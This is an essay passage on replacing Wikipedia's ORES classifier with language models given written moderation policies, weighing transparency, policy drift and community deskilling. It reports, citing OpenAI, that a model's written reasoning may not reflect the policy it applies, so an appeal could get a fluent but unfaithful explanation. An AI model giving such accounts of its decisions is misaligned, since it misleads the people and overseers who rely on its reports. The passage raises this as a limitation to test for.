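Written policies suit the way Wikipedians already work. A volunteer who disagreed with ORES about what counts as damage had to persuade its engineers to change the features or collect new labels. With a written policy, she could propose a sentence, run the old and new versions on last month's edits and post the differences for discussion the same evening. The newcomer could read the rule behind a decision about her. Trained classifiers are no more transparent than models given a written policy because, as OpenAI points out, they never see the policy and only infer it from labelled examples. The Bluesky results show that changing the policy's text changes the verdicts.

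The main objection is that the rule the model applies can come to differ from the published one without anybody noticing. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt, so it is an unreliable check. A newcomer who appealed a decision might get a fluent explanation that had little to do with it. If the supplier updates the model, the rule it applies may change even though nobody has edited the written policy.

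The rules may also change to suit the models. Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will favour simple policies that models apply consistently over ones that depend on context. Wikipedia's neutrality policy would be at risk. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) describes the policy as clear and nuanced, and stresses that neutral articles often come from conflict and deliberation rather than from editors applying rules alone. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) cites research that found language models worse than community experts at detecting breaches of neutrality.

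Neumann and colleagues add that volunteers who stop applying a rule lose the experience they need to revise it. They conclude that language models should only assist people, because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates the drafting as well. It searches the web and writes a moderation policy from a short description of the subject, and its results rival expert-written sections in several areas. A community that used such a system would no longer write or apply its own rule.

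The evidence supports using written policies to find content for people to review, especially when a problem is new or a platform has few labelled examples. It does not support automatic removal where the meaning of a post depends on who wrote it. It also suggests that a readable rule does not make every decision understandable.

A community can still check whether the model applies a rule as intended. The people who wrote the rule could judge a few hundred real cases, then run the model on them after every change to the wording or the model. With 400 cases and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. They should also count how many verdicts flipped, because accuracy can stay the same while individual decisions change, as in the Spotify test. This testing still requires labelled data, but much less than training a classifier does. If the people who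 wrote the rule can't agree whether "Go and practise somewhere else" is harassment, they need to settle that before they ask a model.
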